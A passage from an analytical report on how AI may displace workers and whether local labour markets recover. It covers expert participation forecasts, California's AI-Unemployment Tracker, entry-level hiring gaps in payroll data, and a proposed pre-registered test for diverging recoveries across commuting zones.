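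Whether hours recover depends on how strongly people are assumed to value leisure. In the main version of the model, people work slightly less as they become richer, but total hours are 0.3 percent higher after 15 years. If people value leisure more strongly, hours are still 0.5 percent lower after 15 years. In that case, people with higher incomes would be choosing to work less, which is very different from the labour-force exit that follows plant closures.

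History gives some support to the idea that new employers replace old jobs. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms that first hired workers in 1978 or later, as computers were spreading, provided 42 percent of American payroll jobs by 1998. Over the same 20 years, older firms lost 5.7 million jobs. The figures track jobs by employer, so they do not show whether computers caused the change or where people who lost jobs at older firms went.

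New work may also appear late in official statistics, because founders and contractors are not on a payroll. With an average delay of one to three years, the 0.23 percent dip would look like a fall of 0.6 to 1 percent, and the recovery would seem to take 8 to 12 years instead of about 7. So far, industries more exposed to AI have not lost significantly more payroll jobs than others. Esposito and Zhang point out that their gradual case predicts this, but that we would also see it if AI had no effect on employment.

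### What economists expect

Expert forecasts do not depend on a single model, but their assumptions are harder to identify. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public, asking for predictions under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, though businesses may take longer to adopt it. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. The survey closed in February 2026, so their estimate does not reflect later advances.

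The table shows the economists' median forecasts of the labour force participation rate, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The overall forecast reflects how likely they think each scenario is.

| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Overall forecast | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Rapid progress | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Difference between slow and rapid | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |

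Much of the decline would happen even if AI progress were slow, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of AI from the difference between slow and rapid progress. That difference is 4.2 percentage points by 2050, or about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They describe this as roughly half of the decline under rapid progress, although their own calculation gives 60 percent.

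The difference nearly doubles between 2030 and 2050. If the economists expected a temporary disruption followed by recovery, it should shrink. Displaced workers giving up on work also can't explain all of it, because almost everyone under 65 in 2050 is now under 42, and many are still children. After earlier shocks, local employment often recovered because young people found different kinds of work. The rapid forecast implies that this would not fully happen, or that later generations would choose to work less. The survey covers only two dates and does not follow individuals, so its results are consistent with either possibility.

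The economists expect most of the effect to appear outside the unemployment rate, which they forecast at only about 6 percent under rapid progress. Combining the medians for participation and unemployment gives an employment-to-population ratio of about 52 percent in 2050, compared with 60 percent at the start of 2025. Lower participation accounts for nearly nine tenths of that fall. The calculation is rough because the two medians come from separate questions, but the result is nearly the opposite of that in the model by Korinek and colleagues, where the whole loss appears as unemployment.

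These numbers are very uncertain. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey team, gives an 80 percent range of 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress. The Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2 percent, 3 points higher than even the economists' forecast for slow progress. The economists also disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would not by itself settle the disagreement about jobs.

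Seventy-two percent of the economists supported a retraining programme for workers who leave jobs at high risk of automation. They expected it to raise participation by 1 percentage point in 2030 under rapid progress, offsetting nearly half of the 2.2-point difference, but they saw only a 10 percent chance that the government would adopt it. There is some evidence that such programmes work. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that federal aid for workers displaced by trade raised their total earnings by more than $18,000. A programme that works for a limited number of people could still face the queue Levy Yeyati describes if millions needed it at once.

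### Narrative scenarios

Some of the best-known scenarios are stories rather than calculations. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini alarmed financial markets with one in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028 and badly damages the wider economy. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan argues that this timeline is too fast, because most companies are slow to change and customers want reliable service. But he thinks the outcome could be worse in some respects, depending on who profits from AI.

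Rajan describes two possibilities. In one, a few AI companies dominate the market and charge high prices. Their customers still save money by laying off office workers, who then compete for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which lowers wages in those jobs. In the other, competition keeps AI cheap. Businesses that use it can lower their prices and sell more, which creates jobs elsewhere.

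Whether a town of builders, cooks and carers gains or loses from AI could depend on whether demand for their work grows faster than displaced office workers move into it. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, demand grows faster, and wages outside the cognitive occupations are a third higher than they would have been without AI. In Rajan's AI oligopoly scenario, the newcomers arrive faster than demand grows, and the same kinds of workers lose pay. Korinek and colleagues assume how difficult it is to switch, and Rajan gives no numbers, so neither work establishes which outcome is more likely.

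Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* outlines two scenarios for 2030 that the organisation prepared for a workshop with unions, companies and civil society groups. In the "Fast" scenario, AI and robotics improve more quickly than they do now, and jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. This scenario assumes a lack of recovery, just as forecasts based on history assume a rebound. It is still useful for planning because participants can ask which policies they would need in place by 2030.

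In the "Slow" scenario, AI improves more slowly over time and mostly affects office work. More people end up with too few hours, temporary contracts or unpredictable incomes. Unemployment does not rise enough to prompt governments to act.

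## Measurements that would reveal diverging recoveries early

Models and forecasts differ on whether workers displaced by AI would find new jobs, queue for them or give up looking. Data gathered during the transition could show which is happening, and where. Unemployment rates alone would not be enough, since local rates converged after the Great Recession even though people from the hardest-hit areas were still less likely to have work.

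### Four tests for an indicator

A good indicator meets four tests. It changes, and the new figures are published, within about a year of the damage. It is available for small areas such as counties or commuting zones. It detects jobs that employers never created as well as jobs they cut. It stays accurate when an area's residents change. The next table rates nine indicators on these tests. The ratings are judgements, and "partly" often means that the answer depends on the place.

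| Indicator | Moves early | Small areas | Detects jobs never created | Reliable when residents change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-job hiring of the young | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employment of pre-shock residents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-employment within a year | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Arrivals and departures | No | Yes | Partly | Measures the change itself |
| Disability and early-retirement claims | No | Yes | No | No |
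| House prices | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Local service jobs | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Business formation | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Tax receipts | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

For each indicator, the second table lists the main US data source, roughly how long the figures take to appear, and a factor that could make a healthy area look damaged.

| Indicator | Data source | Delay | Likely false alarm |
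|---|---|---|---|
| First-job hiring of the young | Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators (hires by age and county) | 9–12 months | More young people stay in education |
| Employment of pre-shock residents | Linked tax or payroll records, with restricted access | 1–3 years | Residents become self-employed and drop out of payroll records |
| Re-employment within a year | State wage records matched to benefit claims | About 18 months after the layoff | People find work in another state |
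| Arrivals and departures | Address changes on tax returns | About 2 years | High house prices keep newcomers away |
| Disability and early-retirement claims | Social Security counts by county | About a year | The population ages |
| House prices | Federal house price index | 2–3 months | Mortgage rates rise |
| Local service jobs | Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | 5–6 months | Shoppers move online |
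| Business formation | Census Bureau's business applications | 2 weeks for states, much longer for counties | A temporary surge in applications ends |
| Tax receipts | State and local revenue reports | 1–3 months | Share prices fall or the state cuts taxes |

None of the nine measures passes every test. Among those that are publicly available, hiring of young people comes closest, because an employer can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. The Census data do not identify first jobs, so hires of people in their early twenties have to serve as a proxy. The number of hires also falls if young people move away, so it should be reported with the number of young residents.

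A hiring rate that divides hires by current employment can make a shrinking industry look healthy. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to study workers aged 22 to 24. In the 20 percent of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Their hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer workers to divide by. For example, an industry that employs 1,000 young people and hires 300 a year has a hiring rate of 30 percent. If it shrinks to 880 and hires 264, the rate is still 30 percent, but 36 fewer young people get a job each year.

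Only the employment of pre-shock residents directly shows whether people have recovered. This measure is delayed, so it is better for checking early warnings than for giving them.

The faster indicators often change for reasons unrelated to employment. Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026), which summarises a press release from the governor's office, reports that state revenue since April was $7.7 billion above forecast. California depends heavily on taxing high incomes and investment gains, so a boom in AI shares could raise its revenue even if office workers were struggling to find jobs. Business applications have a similar problem, because a laid-off programmer who registers a consultancy and finds no clients counts the same as a start-up that will soon hire fifty people.

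A drop in the number of people moving away is also an unreliable sign of a community's health, because departures fell in American areas hit by Chinese imports.

Measurement errors can also make losses look larger than they are. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that standard statistics can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. If AI creates occupations that have no classification code yet, analysts who track employment by occupation may see the old jobs disappear before they see the new ones.

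### California's tracker of benefit claims

California was the first state to track unemployment benefit claims by AI exposure. Its AI-Unemployment Tracker is a joint project of the state's employment department and the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California.

People who apply for benefits choose their last occupation from a list. The tracker gives each occupation two exposure scores, one based on the task ratings that EIG also used and the other on how often people use Anthropic's Claude for the occupation's tasks. Occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as software developer and customer service representative, count as highly exposed. The tracker then counts each month's claims by exposure group in 14 regions, based on where applicants live.

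California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* published its October 2026 data on November 12, 12 days after the month ended. The seasonally adjusted three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell from about 50,500 to 49,800 a month on the first measure and from 65,800 to 64,500 on the second. Both changes were within the normal range. The seasonal adjustment matters because in September the adjusted figures rose slightly while the unadjusted average on the first measure fell by 4.4 percent.

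Over a longer period, California shows no sign of a statewide surge in unemployment insurance claims from highly exposed occupations. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) reports that these occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–19, an increase that is not statistically significant.

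Some groups did worse. Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state.

AI probably did not start the Bay Area's rise, though it may have contributed. The average AI exposure of people claiming benefits there began to climb several months before ChatGPT came out, when technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring. Hyman and colleagues think this reversal is a less convincing explanation for claims that were still high in 2026, but they do not attribute those claims to AI.

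The tracker misses the self-employed, people whose legal status makes them ineligible for benefits, and those who find a new job or leave the labour force without claiming. It also misses many young workers, because they have not earned enough to qualify. The charts omit people aged 16 to 25 because the numbers are too small to be reliable, although the downloadable data include them. Benefits are capped at $450 a week, so a well-paid engineer with savings has less reason to apply.

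A claim also marks only the start of a spell without work. If claims return to normal, layoffs have subsided, but the people who claimed earlier may still be jobless. Unemployment in San Francisco and San Jose fell in the year to June 2026 even though claims from exposed occupations had stayed high. The laid-off workers might have found jobs, moved away or stopped looking, and the tracker cannot show which. California could find out by matching the claims to its own wage records a year later, though those records would not include people who took jobs in other states.

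### Layoff notices and employers' stated reasons

Layoff notices can give a warning before anyone claims benefits. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or carrying out a mass layoff. The notices are public and name the employer and the site, so they can show where a large layoff will happen.

Hyman and colleagues used layoff notices to check the California tracker. They identified six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs in 2024 and 2025 to AI, and took the planned layoff dates from the notices. Benefit claims by these employers' workers had been about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people in highly exposed occupations. About 58 percent of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks.

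This confirms that large layoffs show up in the tracker. Any mass layoff of software developers would produce the same jump, though, so it doesn't confirm that the tracker can distinguish layoffs caused by AI from others. It also suggests that the tracker could miss 1,000 extra layoffs a month in highly exposed occupations. At a claim rate of 58 percent, those layoffs would add about 580 claims, which is less than October's ordinary change of 700.

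Layoff notices miss most small or gradual cuts. Federal law normally requires a notice only when a layoff affects at least 50 people at one site, so a company could dismiss 40 people at each of 30 offices, 1,200 in total, without filing one. Notices also list where people work, which may be far from where they live, and some planned layoffs never happen.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are even less reliable. A company with falling sales may tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that is replacing people with AI may avoid saying so to protect its reputation. A company that cuts staff to pay for computing power could also truthfully say that AI was the reason, even if no AI system was doing their work. An economist quoted by S&P Global (2025) did not think AI was replacing many jobs yet, but suggested that heavy investment in AI might be displacing hiring.

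Notices and stated reasons are therefore most useful for deciding where to look. A cluster of notices in one county would justify checking its hiring and employment figures, but a lack of notices would not show that a county was safe.

### The jobs that employers never filled

Layoffs can stay low while employment in an occupation shrinks. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts and a tenth of them quit or retire each year. If the firm stops replacing them, it will have about 73 analysts after three years. Nobody has been laid off, so there are no layoff notices or benefit claims. The loss falls on graduates who would have filled the vacancies, and they may never learn that those jobs would have existed.

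In a November 2026 report, the nonprofit RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, argue that something like this is happening nationally. According to Irwin and Brown, the report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if the 2005–19 trend had continued. The report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

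Layoff figures barely showed this. *Unemployment claims drop to lowest since mid-July, though public anxiety remains* (Vacar, 2026) reports that new benefit claims fell to 196,000 in one week of September 2026, far below expert forecasts. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* finds that employers in AI-exposed occupations have been adding experienced workers while keeping entry-level numbers flat, and notes that this pattern does not appear in jobless claims or in the official count of people leaving their jobs.

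The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumed trend. If the projected path were 1 percent too high, the shortfall would shrink by about 330,000, or more than a fifth. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on preparing workers for AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

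Job adverts provide some evidence that AI is involved. In the year to June 2026, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. This makes a general slump in hiring a less likely explanation, though industries that use AI heavily also tend to have hired most aggressively during the pandemic.

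### The Canaries Dashboard and workers aged 22 to 25

Stanford's Canaries Dashboard can detect missing hires because it counts the people on company payrolls. Its data come from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. It is called "Canaries" because young workers in jobs exposed to AI may be the first to show its effects.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) is a dashboard that gives the average yearly change in employment since ChatGPT's release. It follows the same firms over a rolling five-year period. At launch it covered about 25,000 firms, which in November 2022 employed 4.6 million people whose occupations were on record. The dashboard ranks more than 730 occupations by AI exposure and divides them into five groups.

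| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the research behind the dashboard. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

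The young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19 percent gap. Nearly half of that gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs rather than from lost jobs. Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people, and base pay has changed little so far.

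### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept growing well after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly assists them. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice. That is what one would expect if AI can replace book learning more easily than experience.

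But they also report several weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Since the data were improved, estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the researchers' choices.

Other studies reach different conclusions, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but no greater at firms that encouraged staff to use AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the spread of remote work could explain why young people's share of hiring had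 fallen in exposed jobs.

The earliest losses may also have come too soon for AI to have caused them. Tucker found that hiring of young workers dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, but few employers could have replaced recruits with a new chatbot within weeks. Tucker estimates that monetary policy, including interest rates, could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, but not the sudden drop in hires. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and that the earlier losses probably had other causes.

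The growth of the gap since 2024 is therefore better evidence of an AI effect than the initial drop. The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with AI as the main cause, although employees may use AI without encouragement and employers may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. AI probably explains some of the gap, but these studies do not establish how much.

The dashboard has other limits for judging recovery. It publishes no local results, although ADP's records include locations. It also leaves out new firms, which could make a recovery look weaker than it is. If Esposito and Zhang are right that new employers eventually provide much of the new work, the dashboard would omit many of those jobs.

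The dashboard also counts jobs in each occupation instead of following people. For example, employment of young home health aides has grown, and some of them might otherwise have become customer service representatives. After telephone exchanges were automated, young women's employment held up because they found other work. The same could be happening now, even if the gap in exposed occupations never closes. To find out, researchers would need to know what share of all young people in an area have jobs and what those jobs pay.

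### A test to set up before the shock

After an AI shock, analysts could find evidence for almost any conclusion by choosing convenient areas and dates. The following proposal would prevent this by fixing both in advance.

First, researchers would rank commuting zones by the share of their 2022 jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, not by average exposure, which barely differs between areas. They would publish a list of the top and bottom fifths and never revise it. Since nobody knows which exposure measure will be most accurate, they could publish a separate list for each of two or three measures and say beforehand which one they will base their conclusion on.

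Next, they would set rules for dating the shock. It might begin when benefit claims from highly exposed occupations rise 20 percent above their 2023–25 average for two quarters, or when the number of young people hired into those occupations falls 20 percent below its average. Layoffs would count as having subsided once claims stayed within 5 percent of their average for a year. If claims never rose, the shock would end once hiring of young people had not fallen for a year. Other states would need to publish claims by exposure, as California does.

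The main outcome would be the employment-to-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54. The researchers would track people aged 22 to 25 separately, since a hiring freeze would affect them first. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey could provide both, about nine months after each year ends. The calculation is

gap = (Hₜ − H₀) − (Lₜ − L₀)

H is the ratio in the high-exposure areas and L is the ratio in the low-exposure areas. The subscript 0 marks the 2023–25 average and t marks a later year. Subtracting the starting values accounts for any difference in the areas' employment rates before the shock. The next table shows three hypothetical outcomes.

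| | High-exposure areas | Low-exposure areas | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 80.0% | 79.0% | 0 |
| When layoffs subside | 76.0% | 77.5% | −2.5 |
| Three years later: recovery | 79.2% | 78.5% | −0.3 |
| Three years later: lasting divergence | 77.2% | 78.5% | −2.3 |
| Three years later: decline everywhere | 77.2% | 76.2% | 0 |

The dividing line would be half the gap at the time layoffs subside, or 1.25 points in this example. If the margin of error is 0.6 points, the gap after three years is at most 0.9 points in the recovery case, which counts against lasting divergence. In the divergence case it is at least 1.7 points, which counts in favour. A measured gap of 1.3 points would leave the result undecided, because the true gap could lie on either side of the line. The researchers would repeat the test after five years to allow for a slow recovery.

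In the last row of the table, the gap closes completely, but only because employment in the low-exposure areas fell as well. There is no lasting divergence, but no recovery either. The researchers would therefore need to report the employment ratios alongside the gap.

Newcomers could also close the gap even if many of the original residents had not recovered. For example, the high-exposure areas might return to 79.2 percent while tax records show that people who lived there before the shock are still 2 points less likely to work than similar people from low-exposure areas. Checking for this would take a year or two longer and should include people who have moved away.

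Before relying on the test, the researchers should run it on earlier years. If employment in the high-exposure areas was already falling by 0.2 points a year relative to the others, a gap of 1 point after five years would not be evidence of an AI effect. Technology hubs also have booms and busts unrelated to AI, so repeating the comparison without the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle would help.

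With a margin of error of 0.6 points, even a complete recovery would give a clear result only if the initial gap exceeded 1.2 points. If AI spread job losses as evenly as EIG expects, the gap might never become that large, and researchers would have to compare occupations and age groups instead.

Hiring figures could provide a hint before the three-year result is available. Suppose that a year after layoffs subside, employers in the high-exposure areas are still hiring far fewer people in their early twenties, while the number of young residents has barely changed. That would be a reason to expect lasting divergence and to offer help without waiting for the full result.
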